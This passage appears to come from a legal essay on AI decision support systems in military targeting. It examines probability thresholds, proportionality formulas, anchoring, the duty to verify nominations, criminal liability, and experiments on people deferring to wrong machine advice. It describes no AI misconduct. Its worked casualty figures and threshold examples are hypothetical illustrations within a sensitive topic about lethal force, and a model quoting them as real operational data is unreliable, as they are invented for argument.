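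The 10 per cent result shows why that warning is needed. The inequality has no lower limit, so a high enough value can outweigh almost any doubt, and the ban on speculative attacks has to come from outside the formula. Haque's standard would also exclude the attack, because when someone is probably a civilian, the evidence against his being one cannot clearly outweigh the evidence for it.

In this formula, a targeting system's calibrated score could supply PTI and PTM, which are factual claims that can in principle be right or wrong, but not VUH or VDE. No data set can establish how much a civilian's life should count against disrupting a command post, so a system that put numbers on VUH and VDE would be repeating someone's choice.

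### Can a threshold fixed in advance assess an individual case?

When an army sets a nomination threshold, it decides how much doubt to accept before it knows whom it will nominate. The law tolerates such advance decisions in some settings. Corn gives the example of conventional war, where artillery may fire at a position that counter-battery radar has calculated from incoming shells, even if no one has observed the target. The shells are direct evidence of what the target is doing. A score built from phone records and addresses relies on proxies, so the case for a fixed threshold is much weaker.

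One problem is that a threshold applies to a whole list, while the rule on doubt protects each person on it. At the middle threshold in the earlier worked example, 65 per cent of the people nominated were fighters, which satisfies "more likely than not" for the list as a whole. But only about 40 per cent of the people added when the threshold dropped from high to middle were fighters. The same standard would rule out attacking any of them without further evidence that the person was probably a fighter.

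A high score may also be based on almost no evidence about the individual. If 80 per cent of the men in a mountain camp are fighters and the rest are cooks, traders and prisoners, any man chosen at random has an 80 per cent probability of being a fighter. Every man in the camp would then meet a 75 per cent threshold, although the army had learned nothing about any of them except where he was. Haque's requirement that evidence have enough weight to justify a belief addresses this problem. The ICRC's study of customary law similarly warns that "one cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear dubious".

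The circumstances at the time of the attack also matter. A man asleep at home and a man digging beside a military road may both score 65 per cent, but the cases differ in urgency, in the consequences of waiting, and in what a drone crew could learn by watching. An approver who checks only whether the score exceeds the threshold ignores these differences.

A threshold is easier to defend as a minimum requirement than as sufficient grounds for a strike. "Near certainty" was a minimum in American policy. Officials could not approve a strike that fell short of it, but they could still refuse one that met it. A score threshold can work the same way if the reviewer considers information that the score omits and can reject a person as a target even when their score exceeds the threshold. If exceeding the threshold is enough for approval, the army has assessed only a class of cases, when it chose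 the threshold, and nobody has assessed the individual case.

### How much harm is "expected"?

Proportionality raises the problem of numbers again, because it depends on harm that has not yet happened. The Protocol's drafters chose the words "expected to cause" over "create a risk of", which suggests that a remote possibility is not enough. Schmitt and Schauss propose that an attack is disproportionate if

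Σ [VCIV × PCD] is excessive relative to [VDE × PDE]

VCIV is the value attributed to each civilian or civilian object at risk, PCD is the probability of harm to each, and Σ means that the attacker adds up the results. "Excessive" is interpreted here as a significant imbalance, judged from the position of a reasonable attacker, so a slight imbalance does not make an attack unlawful.

Experts disagree about whether harm should count for less when it is less likely. Suppose a strike on a car has a 90 per cent chance of killing two bystanders and a 10 per cent chance of bringing down a building with 20 residents. Schmitt and Schauss recommend weighting harm by its probability, which gives an expected toll of 3.8 deaths. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare counts only harm that is more likely than not, which gives two. The majority view in the *Tallinn Manual*, on cyber operations, is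 that harm counts in full if an attacker reasonably expects it and not at all if it is speculative. That gives two or 22, depending on how the attacker classifies the 10 per cent risk.

There is also disagreement about whether to count indirect harm. If a strike cuts the power to a hospital, patients may die days later. Schmitt and Schauss would include such deaths if they were foreseeable, while the American manual, in the edition they discuss, excludes remote harms because they are hard to predict. Developers of an estimation tool must take a position on each of these points. An officer who sees only "expected civilian deaths: 2" may not know that the figure depends on a legal choice.

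### The argument against quantification

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI advice may reduce proportionality to a numerical computation and sideline the judgement that the law requires. Dorsey accepts that these tools can improve situational awareness and sometimes help to protect civilians. The argument, which Dorsey has since developed further, has the following steps:

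1. An attacker must take all feasible precautions first. Proportionality concerns the civilian harm that remains after them.
2. Whether the remaining harm is excessive is a judgement about a particular situation, and no formula can make it.
3. Numbers anchor judgement. Once people have seen an estimate or a permitted limit, they stay close to it.
4. Armed forces were already turning such judgements into numbers before they had AI, and AI advice extends the habit with greater speed and on a larger scale.
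5. Growing reliance on AI advice therefore risks producing attacks that satisfy a number but break the law.

The first step has firm support in Article 57, under which even a proportionate strike is unlawful if the attacker could feasibly have spared more civilians. Schmitt and Schauss agree, though they are much more comfortable with formulas. Suppose a commander may accept up to 15 civilian deaths, and the software predicts 12 for a strike at noon. The estimate covers only that strike unless someone requests alternatives, and 12 is within the limit, so the commander has no prompt to ask whether a strike at midnight would achieve the same result and kill only two people.

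Lawyers also widely accept that proportionality is a matter of judgement rather than calculation. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol refers to a "fairly broad margin of judgment". But not all of these lawyers reject numbers. The British manual describes the military advantage as "identifiable and quantifiable".

#### From hamlets to casualty limits

During the Vietnam War, the United States used the Hamlet Evaluation System to rate the progress of pacification from indicators such as enemy presence and government control. The precise-looking ratings rested on subjective reports, and some people manipulated the data. Critics later coined the term "McNamara fallacy", after US defense secretary Robert McNamara, for the error of relying on what can be measured and treating everything else as irrelevant.

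Estimates of collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property) also go back to the Cold War. They first dealt mainly with infrastructure and later with deaths. The modern American method accounts for the weapon, the distance from the blast, the population density and the strength of buildings. Supporting tools include a table of how many people are likely to be in a given kind of place and a program nicknamed "Bugsplat". Such models often omit secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition set off by a bomb, and longer-term effects, such as the loss of a water supply.

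A further step was the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander must ask a higher authority for approval. The United States sometimes set it at zero. It reportedly used 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in the later campaign against Islamic State the number varied with the type of target and how built-up the area was. The Pentagon had dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine by 2018. Dorsey sees in such values the same reasoning that now produces risk matrices and automated target lists. The reported allowances for civilian deaths in Gaza are part of the same debate.

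Although this history shows that the numbers existed before the AI, it is harder to establish whether they made decisions worse. The Hamlet ratings are good evidence that bad inputs can produce misleading statistics, but they measured political control, not expected deaths. A collateral damage estimate may equally have led commanders to choose a smaller bomb or cancel a strike. The history is therefore better evidence that the habit of relying on numbers exists than that it harms civilians.

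#### Do numbers anchor commanders?

Anchoring is the tendency to let a first figure influence later estimates. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration in 1974. They spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

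A casualty estimate from the capabilities analysis could anchor a commander's later decision on the strike. If a drone crew then reports more people in the street, the commander may not raise the estimate enough. A cut-off value could also anchor the commander's judgement of how many deaths are acceptable. If the limit is 15, a strike that will kill ten people may seem moderate, although ten deaths may be clearly excessive if the target is a single lookout.

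The psychological effect is well established, but its application to commanders is an inference. It may be weaker in commanders than in the laboratory, because military staffs have training, legal advisers and several stages of review, which the volunteers lacked. It could also be stronger, because a casualty estimate, unlike a spinning wheel, is relevant to the decision. Commanders therefore have good reason to give the estimate weight, and it is difficult to tell when they give it too much. Experiments on deference to machine advice address the related question of whether people follow recommendations, which is different from being drawn towards a number.

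AI could strengthen the effect by supplying more numbers, earlier and for more targets. It could also weaken the effect if the software updated an estimate as soon as a crowd appeared. The outcome depends on how armies design and use their systems.

### When advice takes over the legal reasoning

Legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, whom Dorsey cites on how people and software interact in targeting, focuses on the reasoning instead of the number. Applying the proportionality rule means deciding which facts matter, weighing them and being able to justify the result. If software does part of this work, the commander may do less of it, even while still signing the order.

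The objection is strongest against a system that recommends an answer, such as "proportionate" or "not proportionate". A machine learning system could produce such an answer only by comparing the proposed attack with earlier ones in its training data. It might find that strikes on bridges were usually approved when about five deaths were expected. But the bridge in the proposed attack may be the only route to a hospital, or the enemy may have withdrawn that morning. A lawyer would consider whether either fact changed the answer, even if it had never come up before, while the software would give it weight only if its data happened to represent it. The system would also learn the standards of whoever approved the past attacks, including their mistakes.

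Still, this argument is largely about a possible product, since the reported systems mostly identify targets or estimate effects. But Woodcock's concern also extends to software that only supplies information, which is much closer to present practice.

Suppose a display shows seven people in a house and labels three of them fighters and four civilians. The commander weighs four possible civilian deaths against the advantage of the strike. But that count already depends on a legal judgement about who is a civilian, because the deaths of fighters do not count as civilian harm. If the system labelled the three as fighters because they were young men with guns, in a region where many farmers carry guns, all seven might be civilians, and the commander could reach the wrong result even with sound reasoning.

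To avoid this, someone has to know why the system labelled those three people as it did, how often such labels are wrong, and how the label affected the decision. Otherwise the commander cannot scrutinise the figure beforehand, and a court will have little to examine afterwards. The commander does not need to understand every weight in a neural network.

Woodcock argues more broadly that the law requires decisions of a certain quality and does not only judge them by their effects, and so rejects the question of whether AI could comply with IHL "better" than people. Statistics on civilian deaths could not settle this claim, because it is about what the law is for. Someone who cares mainly about outcomes may reply that a poorly reasoned decision that spares a family is better than a careful one that kills it. The reasonable commander standard gives some support to both sides, since it covers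 both how a commander uses information and what the commander concludes.

### What can be said for numbers

Corn defends cut-off values by arguing that they told a commander when to send a decision to someone more senior and were never meant to define lawful harm. Schmitt and Schauss describe the American estimation method similarly, as a way to determine the level at which an attack needs approval and not strictly as a tool for assessing proportionality.

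This is a good answer to anyone who treats a cut-off value as permission to strike, but its practical effect depends on the number. A cut-off of zero adds a check by sending every strike expected to kill a civilian to a senior officer, whereas a cut-off of 30 lets a junior commander approve a strike that may kill 29 people without that review. The answer also does not address anchoring, because a figure can influence judgement whatever it was meant to do. An army that uses cut-off values would have to make sure commanders still assess necessity, precautions and proportionality for strikes below the limit.

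A second defence of using numbers is that people who reject them still use probabilities. An officer who thinks that a building is "probably empty" has made a vague estimate. Probabilistic arguments can also favour civilians. In the case against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the prosecution argued that any assessment of the military advantage of shelling a target must include the chance of hitting it. It said that if that chance is minimal and harm to civilians is guaranteed, the target's abstract importance cannot justify the attack.

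The point holds for the factual parts of the judgement. "Probably empty" and "80 per cent likely to be empty" are the same kind of claim, and the second is clearer. The point does not hold for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, because a commander who considers ten deaths excessive for a minor target is not estimating a quantity that software could measure more exactly. The argument against quantification is therefore strongest against putting numbers on the V terms in Schmitt and Schauss's formulas and on the word "excessive", and much weaker against putting numbers on the P terms.

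Auditors can also check numerical estimates against results. If a staff predicts two civilian deaths in each of 100 strikes and investigators later count 500 deaths, the estimates were too low by a factor of two and a half. Auditors can't measure the error in a statement like "I considered the risk acceptable" this way. They could also look for suspicious patterns in the estimates. If the limit is 15 and an unusual number of estimates come out at 14, staff may be adjusting the inputs to avoid asking for approval, much as officials once manipulated the Hamlet ratings. Critics of quantification also recommend comparing the harm predicted before attacks with the harm found afterwards.

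An audit needs people to count the dead and records to compare with the estimates. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. It scrapped a database of civilian harm records while developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the school strike in Minab. The assistant may process reports faster, but it cannot check a prediction against deaths that nobody has investigated.

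## How much checking does the law require, and when is reliance on wrong advice a breach?

Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. When an AI decision support system nominates thousands of people, the officer who reviews each name before a strike is the last of several people who could have kept a civilian off the list. How much checking the law requires depends on which of these people the duty covers, and on how much delay and effort count as feasible.

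### Where the duty to verify applies

Wolf argues that the duty applies wherever a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian. The table divides the process as he does and adds examples.

| Stage | What can go wrong | A possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Lawyers class a civilian group, such as an armed movement's tax collectors, as lawful targets | Review the legal basis for the whole class |
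| Choice of method | The army picks a fast method that misclassifies more civilians than a slower one | Use the slower method, or limit the fast one to clear cases |
| Choice of features | The chosen traits also fit many civilians | Measure how often the traits mislead, and replace weak ones |
| Threshold | The army sets it so low that most of the added names are civilians | Raise it and accept that more fighters escape |
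| Human confirmation | A reviewer approves a wrong nomination | Give reviewers more time, training or information |
| Identification and location | The army follows the wrong person or strikes the wrong building | Confirm identity by a second means before the attack |

Wolf argues from the purpose of the rule that the duty to verify covers every stage. Legal commentaries usually illustrate verification with questions of qualification, such as whether a particular bridge serves the enemy's army. But in 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for a different building, not because anyone thought an embassy was a military objective. If the duty covered only qualification, an air force could study a factory for weeks, establish that it made weapons, and then lawfully bomb from so high that its pilots hit a similar factory nearby.

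AI advice also makes it more likely that an army will neglect one of two checks. A soldier who meets an armed stranger has to decide whether he belongs to the enemy group, while a team hunting a named commander has to confirm that the man in front of them is that commander. Each usually has to make only one of these checks, but when a system nominates people from their phone records, the army has to make both, at different times and often with different tools. Wolf finds that American and NATO procedures do not clearly separate the two.

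The text of Article 57(2) gives Wolf less support than its purpose does. It addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who selects features a year before a war is not planning an attack. But the officers who later adopt the system do plan attacks, and they can ask how it works, change the threshold or refuse to use it. In 2000 a committee reviewing NATO's bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets, and must also direct forces to identify targets properly during operations. On that view, the duty already extends beyond the individual strike.

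### What makes a precaution feasible?

Almost every check places some military burden on the attacker. It may take staff time, delay an operation, expose troops to danger or let a real fighter escape. Wolf reads "feasible" to mean that a precaution is obligatory if its humanitarian benefit, meaning the civilians it would save from death or injury, outweighs this burden.

Wolf acknowledges that weighing a precaution's burdens against its benefits is unusual in IHL. A state can't, for example, plead that the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects is too burdensome to obey. He therefore limits his reading to attacks that would satisfy distinction and proportionality even without the precaution. He also declines to borrow the "excessive" standard from the proportionality rule. Someone has to decide whether the burden or the benefit prevails, but he does not say how many civilian lives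 saved would justify a day's delay.

Other readings require more checking than Wolf's. The usual definition of "feasible" is practicable in the circumstances, which depends mainly on what a force can do, rather than on whether doing it is worthwhile, as Wolf's reading does. Suppose a drone is free for ten minutes to look at a house before a strike, but only one nomination in a hundred is wrong. On Wolf's reading, a commander might send the drone elsewhere because the expected benefit of looking is small. The commander would need a better reason on the stricter reading, because the look is plainly practicable.

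The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol is stricter still. It requires planners with "only slight doubt" to call for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance (quoted in Voss, 2025, *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*). Any probability score below 100 per cent expresses some doubt, so the commentary, taken literally, would require further inquiry into every nomination whenever one was possible. Voss accepts that further inquiry may not be possible, and the ICTY committee described the duty as "high but not absolute", leaving commanders and aircrews some discretion over which resources to use.

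The readings agree about checks that take few resources and catch many errors, and differ most over those that are possible but take many resources or rarely catch errors. Wolf's version is useful because it identifies what a staff should estimate. But the attacker makes both estimates, and an army that has never measured its errors can easily assume that further checks would save few people. Wolf partly addresses this problem by making error measurement the first precaution.

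### What the reviewer contributes

The hypothetical system described earlier nominated 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians. The effect of human confirmation depends on the detection rate, which is the share of wrong nominations the reviewer catches. If the reviewer never rejects a real fighter, the results are as follows.

| Detection rate | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
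|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 7,840 | 30% |
| 50% | 18,000 | 4,900 | 21% |
| 80% | 18,000 | 1,960 | 10% |
| 95% | 18,000 | 490 | 3% |

A reviewer who catches one error in five hardly improves the list, and one who catches four in five still approves almost 2,000 civilians as targets. Reviewers also cannot correct errors made after they confirm a name. If they catch 80 per cent of the wrong names but tracking leads to the right person only nine times in ten, about 81 per cent of strikes would hit a fighter.

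A detection rate also means little without the number of fighters the reviewer wrongly rejects. A reviewer who rejected a fifth of all names at random would have a detection rate of 20 per cent. That would spare 1,960 civilians, but it would also reject 3,600 fighters, and 35 per cent of approvals would still be wrong.

The same example can help show how much review is feasible. Suppose that a one-minute review catches 20 per cent of errors and a half-hour review catches 80 per cent. Fifty reviewers working ten hours a day could give all 27,800 names a minute each in less than a day, but half an hour each would take them four weeks. The longer review would need about 13,400 extra hours and keep another 5,880 civilians off the approved list, or roughly two hours and twenty minutes per civilian. At the high threshold, where only 980 of 12,980 nominations are wrong, the figure rises to about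 eleven hours. Wolf is right that a precaution achieves more when the list is worse, but even eleven hours of desk work is a small burden compared with a mistaken attack on a person.

Delay is a more serious problem than labour, since fighters may move or carry out attacks during those four weeks. But an army can shorten the delay by adding reviewers. With 500 of them, the half-hour reviews would take less than three days in total. Andersin argues, in discussing Lavender, that armies need enough personnel to check a system's recommendations and obtain more information where necessary. An army that buys software to produce nominations faster but doesn't add reviewers has partly caused its own shortage of time.

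### Looking again or looking elsewhere

How many errors a reviewer catches depends on what the reviewer can see. Wolf describes two kinds of check. In a plausibility test, the reviewer judges whether the nomination seems right by looking at it and some of the data behind it. In the other, the reviewer checks the nomination against a feature that the system has not used.

A plausibility test can catch crude mistakes, such as two people with the same name sharing a file or an address that is five years old. But the reviewer relies on the same data as the system. If a relief worker scored highly because he often telephones fighters to arrange safe passage for food, his file will show only that he often telephones fighters, so the nomination will look right to the reviewer too. Wolf also doubts that anyone could retrace how a complex system combined its data in the time that military operations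 usually allow.

New information can break this circle. A drone crew might see the man unloading flour, or an aid agency's staff list might include his name. Intelligence officers routinely combine sources because each misses different things. Voss explains that a photograph cannot show what is inside a building, and that an intercepted conversation reveals at best what the speaker believes. If a blurry image might show either a missile support vehicle or a large civilian van, intercepted radar emissions from the same spot could help identify it.

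Suppose a second source, independent of the system's data, supports the nomination of 90 per cent of the fighters on the list and 20 per cent of the civilians. If the army approves only the names that the second source supports, 16,200 fighters and 1,960 civilians remain, and the share of wrong approvals falls from 35 to about 11 per cent. Now suppose the second source is another analysis of the same phone records, which supports 95 per cent of the nominations whether they are right or wrong. The share of wrong approvals stays at 35 per cent, although two sources now support every approved name. Software that draws on many kinds of intelligence makes this false corroboration harder to avoid, because an officer who finds a supporting report may not know that the system has already used it.

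A check that uses independent information will still miss most errors if that information does little to distinguish civilians from lawful targets. Officers reportedly checked whether the targets Lavender nominated were male, which is one of Wolf's examples of an added feature. If women made up 5 per cent of the 9,800 wrongly nominated civilians, a perfect check of the target's sex would detect 5 per cent of the errors and leave 34 per cent of approvals wrong.

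The law does not require a second source in every case. The ICRC commentary that Voss quotes calls for "a serious check" of the accuracy of information, and a plausibility test may be enough when nothing better is feasible. Even then, the attacker must decide whether the remaining doubt is low enough to permit an attack.

### When the attacker sets the pace

Wolf counts slower operations and fewer processed targets among the military disadvantages of a precaution. Human Rights Watch objects to counting them when the attacker chose the speed. It argues that feasibility is "not infinitely elastic" and that a party that uses AI to shorten the time for verification can't cite the lack of time as an excuse.

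The law lets commanders consider time. The ICTY committee accepted that a commander choosing weapons and methods may consider the timeliness of an attack and the risk to friendly forces. If a mobile rocket launcher is about to fire, people may be killed while the commander checks the target. That pressure comes from the launcher and would exist whatever software the attacker used. A headquarters that demands 1,000 approvals a day creates a different kind of pressure, because a target approved to meet the quota may be no more urgent than it was the day before.

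Many cases fall between these two. An air force that opens a campaign chooses when to start, but it may have good reason to hit dozens of air-defence sites at once, before their crews can shoot down its aircraft. Even though the time pressure is self-imposed, delay could still put aircraft at risk, and it would be odd if the law gave that risk no weight. Yet an attacker who chooses the date also chooses how long to prepare, and its staff can check buildings months in advance. A workable rule would count the advantage that the attacker would lose by delaying a particular strike, but not a slower pace of attack in itself. It would also take into account what the staff could have checked before the time pressure began.

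Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn that if high-speed targeting becomes normal, lawyers may begin to judge what is "reasonable" or "feasible" by what is possible at that speed. This is a prediction, and they cite no court that has accepted such a change. It is plausible because the reasonable commander standard relies on a comparison with other competent commanders. If all of them approve nominations in seconds, an officer who does the same will look ordinary. But a common practice can still be careless, so the comparison should be with what a competent commander would do to meet the duty to verify.

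### When is a mistaken attack excused?

The best-known precedent on mistakes is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered his retreating troops to devastate the Norwegian province of Finnmark in late 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. The pursuit did not come, but an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of wanton devastation. As the ICTY committee summarises the case, he may have been wrong to believe that military necessity required the destruction, but he was not guilty of a crime. Lawyers cite the judgment for the principle that courts should judge commanders on the situation as it appeared at the time.

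An officer who approves a wrong nomination can invoke the same principle, with two qualifications. First, an officer can often check a nomination by looking at the target, whereas Rendulic had to guess the enemy's intentions. Second, the information available to the officer includes more than the system's score. If the file contains a report that the house is a clinic, or the staff has a test showing that the system performs badly in that district, a court can ask why the officer ignored it.

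The ICTY's judgment against General Galić contains a more precise test. According to the tribunal's summary of the judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, in the circumstances and on the available information, to believe that the person is a combatant. To convict someone of attacking civilians in a case of doubt, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the target was a combatant.

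A reasonable belief does not by itself satisfy Article 57. Suppose a well-tested system gives a man a score of 95 per cent, and an officer approves the strike without making a two-minute call that would have shown the man was a doctor. The officer may have reasonably believed that the man was a fighter, so a criminal court would probably acquit. But the call was feasible, so failing to make it breached the duty to verify.

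### What must a commander know about the error rate?

Commanders cannot investigate every target themselves, and according to the ICRC commentary, they do not have to. They may rely on subordinates, as long as someone seriously checks the information. The same should hold for software, if there are good grounds for trusting the result.

Human Rights Watch argues that attackers must be able to foresee, with sufficient confidence, how a system will perform in the circumstances of its use. They can rarely do so from a single manufacturer's figure, such as a false positive rate. To rely sensibly on a list of nominations, a commander would need to know what share of nominations are wrong at the current threshold in the area of operations, how testers established that share, and how many errors the reviewers catch. Voss suggests asking similar questions about any piece of intelligence, including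 what else could explain it and what further information could disprove it.

No treaty sets a maximum error rate. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, finds that states have not agreed on how much error to tolerate in autonomous weapons systems (AWS), and asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make such a system inherently indiscriminate. Bo adds that comparing these systems with people would not settle the question, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

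The ICTY committee reasoned that if precautions have worked in "a very high percentage of cases", failures in a small number do not necessarily show that they are generally inadequate. Defenders of AI advice could cite this against critics who condemn a system because of one terrible strike. But the percentage has to be the share of attacks in which precautions worked, not the share of the whole population that a system classifies correctly. Software errors also tend to repeat. One pilot's misreading of a map is weak evidence that other pilots will make the same mistake, but a system that mistakes relief workers for fighters will keep doing so until somebody changes it. A commander who continues to rely on the unchanged system after the first few such mistakes has a much weaker claim to have acted reasonably.

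### A breach by the state without a guilty individual

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Article 91 of AP I makes it liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". A claimant who alleges a failure to verify must show that the state's forces failed to take a feasible precaution, but need not prove that any particular soldier had a guilty mind. To convict an individual, the prosecution must prove that the accused committed or contributed to a crime and had the required state of mind. The ICTY committee described the mental element of unlawful attack as "intention or recklessness, not simple negligence", and the Galić judgment took the same position. The statute of the International Criminal Court does not make a failure to take precautions a war crime in itself.

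This difference matters most when knowledge is spread across an organisation. Woodcock and Dorsey discuss reports that American intelligence analysts knew database entries relevant to the school in Minab were out of date. A former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency alleged in a documentary that target records went years without review, although internal rules required one every three to five years. If that is right, the United States may have breached its duty to verify, even if nobody had told the officer who approved the strike. A criminal case against that officer would need evidence of what he or she knew.

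Woodcock and Dorsey go further and say that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless rather than accidental. That could support a criminal charge against someone who knew of the problem and let the data remain in use. They also ask whether commanders "should have known" of the danger, which is closer to a test of negligence. Negligence can help show that the state failed in its duty, but under the ICTY's approach it would not show that an individual wilfully attacked civilians.

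### Automation bias and the guilty mind

In cases about autonomous weapons, lawyers first have to establish whose act the attack was. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories under which the act might belong to the weapon system. Decision support systems largely avoid this difficulty because a person orders the strike, and the harder task is to prove what that person was thinking.

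An officer affected by automation bias sincerely trusts the system, and someone who believes that a man is a fighter does not intend to kill a civilian. The officer is not reckless either, if recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. This defence becomes stronger the more the officer trusts the machine, but training can weaken it. An officer who has been taught that three in ten approved names are wrong, and that people tend to overlook such errors, will find it harder to plead ignorance of the risk.

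Suppose a commander knows that reviewers catch only 20 per cent of errors but orders strikes on everyone they approve. The commander can be almost certain that thousands of the 25,840 people on the list are civilians, without knowing which ones. Yet each person, considered alone, is about 70 per cent likely to be a fighter, and a defence lawyer could argue that a reasonable person might believe each one to be a fighter. A prosecutor would reply that the crime lies in the decision to attack the whole list. The Galić test does not settle this, because it concerns what a person could reasonably have believed about an individual victim. The prosecutor's argument would also be harder to make before the International Criminal Court than before the ICTY. Bo cites a 2008 decision of that court for the view that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent.

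According to Bo, no war crimes prosecution had involved an AI-enabled targeting system as of 2025. Bo expects courts to base guilt less on direct intent and more on knowledge of risk, and to pay more attention to omissions, such as failing to supervise a system or stop an attack. The test would then be which risks the accused could foresee and understand.

A reviewer with a minute for each name and no second source could also become a scapegoat, although others set the quota and chose the threshold. Something similar happened in aviation, where responsibility for accidents stayed with pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Misplaced blame is harder to correct when the system is opaque. Andersin notes that war crimes investigators may be unable to establish what went wrong if nobody can trace how a system reached its recommendation.

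The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo was replying, is less worried. Criminal law already excuses a soldier who attacks a vehicle because he genuinely but mistakenly believes it is an enemy tank. Heller argues that an accountability gap for machine errors matters only if it is larger than the existing gap for human errors, and he expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets. Bo accepts that the existing gap is wide but denies that it is inevitable, arguing that the word "mistake" can conceal failures of a whole targeting system. Heller's comparison is fair about individual guilt, because automation bias does not make an honest mistake any more criminal than misreading a map does. It is less persuasive about institutions, which can measure how often their software is wrong before they use it.

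*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues that courts should close the gap by adapting two existing doctrines instead of adopting strict liability, which would punish people regardless of their state of mind. Accessory liability covers those who help others commit crimes. Command responsibility covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and under the International Criminal Court's statute it can apply to a military commander who "should have known" of them. That lower standard would fit a general who never asked about error rates. But software is not a subordinate, and command responsibility ordinarily requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If the reviewer is innocent because they sincerely trusted the system, there may be no crime for which the general could answer.

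## Do people follow wrong machine advice when they identify targets?

Earlier examples assumed that reviewers catch between 0 and 95 per cent of wrong nominations. Experiments on how people respond to machine advice could help show which of these rates is realistic. Much of this research comes from civilian fields such as medicine and aviation. Only a few studies use a task that resembles targeting, and their results conflict. In one, people usually deferred to random advice that contradicted their own judgement about a drone strike, while in another, trainee officers hardly used the machine's advice.

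### Random advice about a drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulated drone missions, one with 135 students in a laboratory and one with 423 American adults online. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike can cause. In each of 12 rounds, they then saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and say how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

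The robot had told participants that it could process such images but might be wrong. It did not actually analyse them, and it disagreed in half of the rounds regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants almost never changed their identification when the robot agreed, but when it disagreed, the students changed theirs in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online participants in 67.3 per cent. Decisions about firing followed the same pattern. After the robot disagreed, 61.9 per cent of the students' decisions and 66.7 per cent of the online participants' decisions went against their first identification.

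UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's press release, rounded these results to "about two-thirds" of people changing their minds and a fall in accuracy from about 70 to about 50 per cent. That fall applies only to rounds where the robot disagreed. The students' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, and their accuracy in these rounds fell to 53.8 per cent. For the online participants, the figures were 65.0 and 41.3 per cent. In the other rounds people kept their first answers, so their accuracy can hardly have changed. If first answers were equally good in both kinds of round, accuracy over the whole task fell to about 63 per cent for the students and 53 per cent for the online group.

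In the rounds with disagreement, the online participants did worse than chance. Most of their first answers were right, so random objections were more often to right answers than to wrong ones.

It is less clear that they were unreasonable. They were unsure of themselves, averaging about 56 out of 100 for confidence, and they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If the robot had been that much better, deferring to it would have made sense. Their mistake was to assume a level of accuracy that nobody had demonstrated. A commander who relies on a list of nominations without asking about its error rate makes a similar mistake.

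The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants deferred to a talking, gesturing humanoid in 67.9 per cent of cases and to a box that displayed its advice as text in 65.1 per cent, which suggests that the result could also apply to software on a screen. Participants were less willing to abandon an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies, so people may resist wrong advice to attack more than wrong advice to hold fire.

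Holbrook and colleagues used a memory test in which participants could not see the symbol again or ask for a second source. The researchers say they did not design it to imitate real target identification. Participants were not recruited for military expertise, and the task was not especially stressful. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether people defer to machines in particular or to any partner who disagrees with them.

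### Does it matter whether the adviser is a machine?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared machine and human advisers. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features obscured. After their first answer, most received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

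Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. They had a reason to switch only when the advice contradicted their first answer, which random advice does about half the time. They could therefore have switched in up to about 46 per cent of those rounds, which is not so far below the rate among Holbrook's students.

Neither kind of adviser was consistently more persuasive. People switched most often for the human analyst when the advisers were well tested, but more often for the algorithm when they were still in testing. At least in this task, much of what looks like trust in machines may be ordinary deference to advice. Such deference can still do harm, because an officer who approves a wrong nomination by deferring to a colleague has also failed to verify it.

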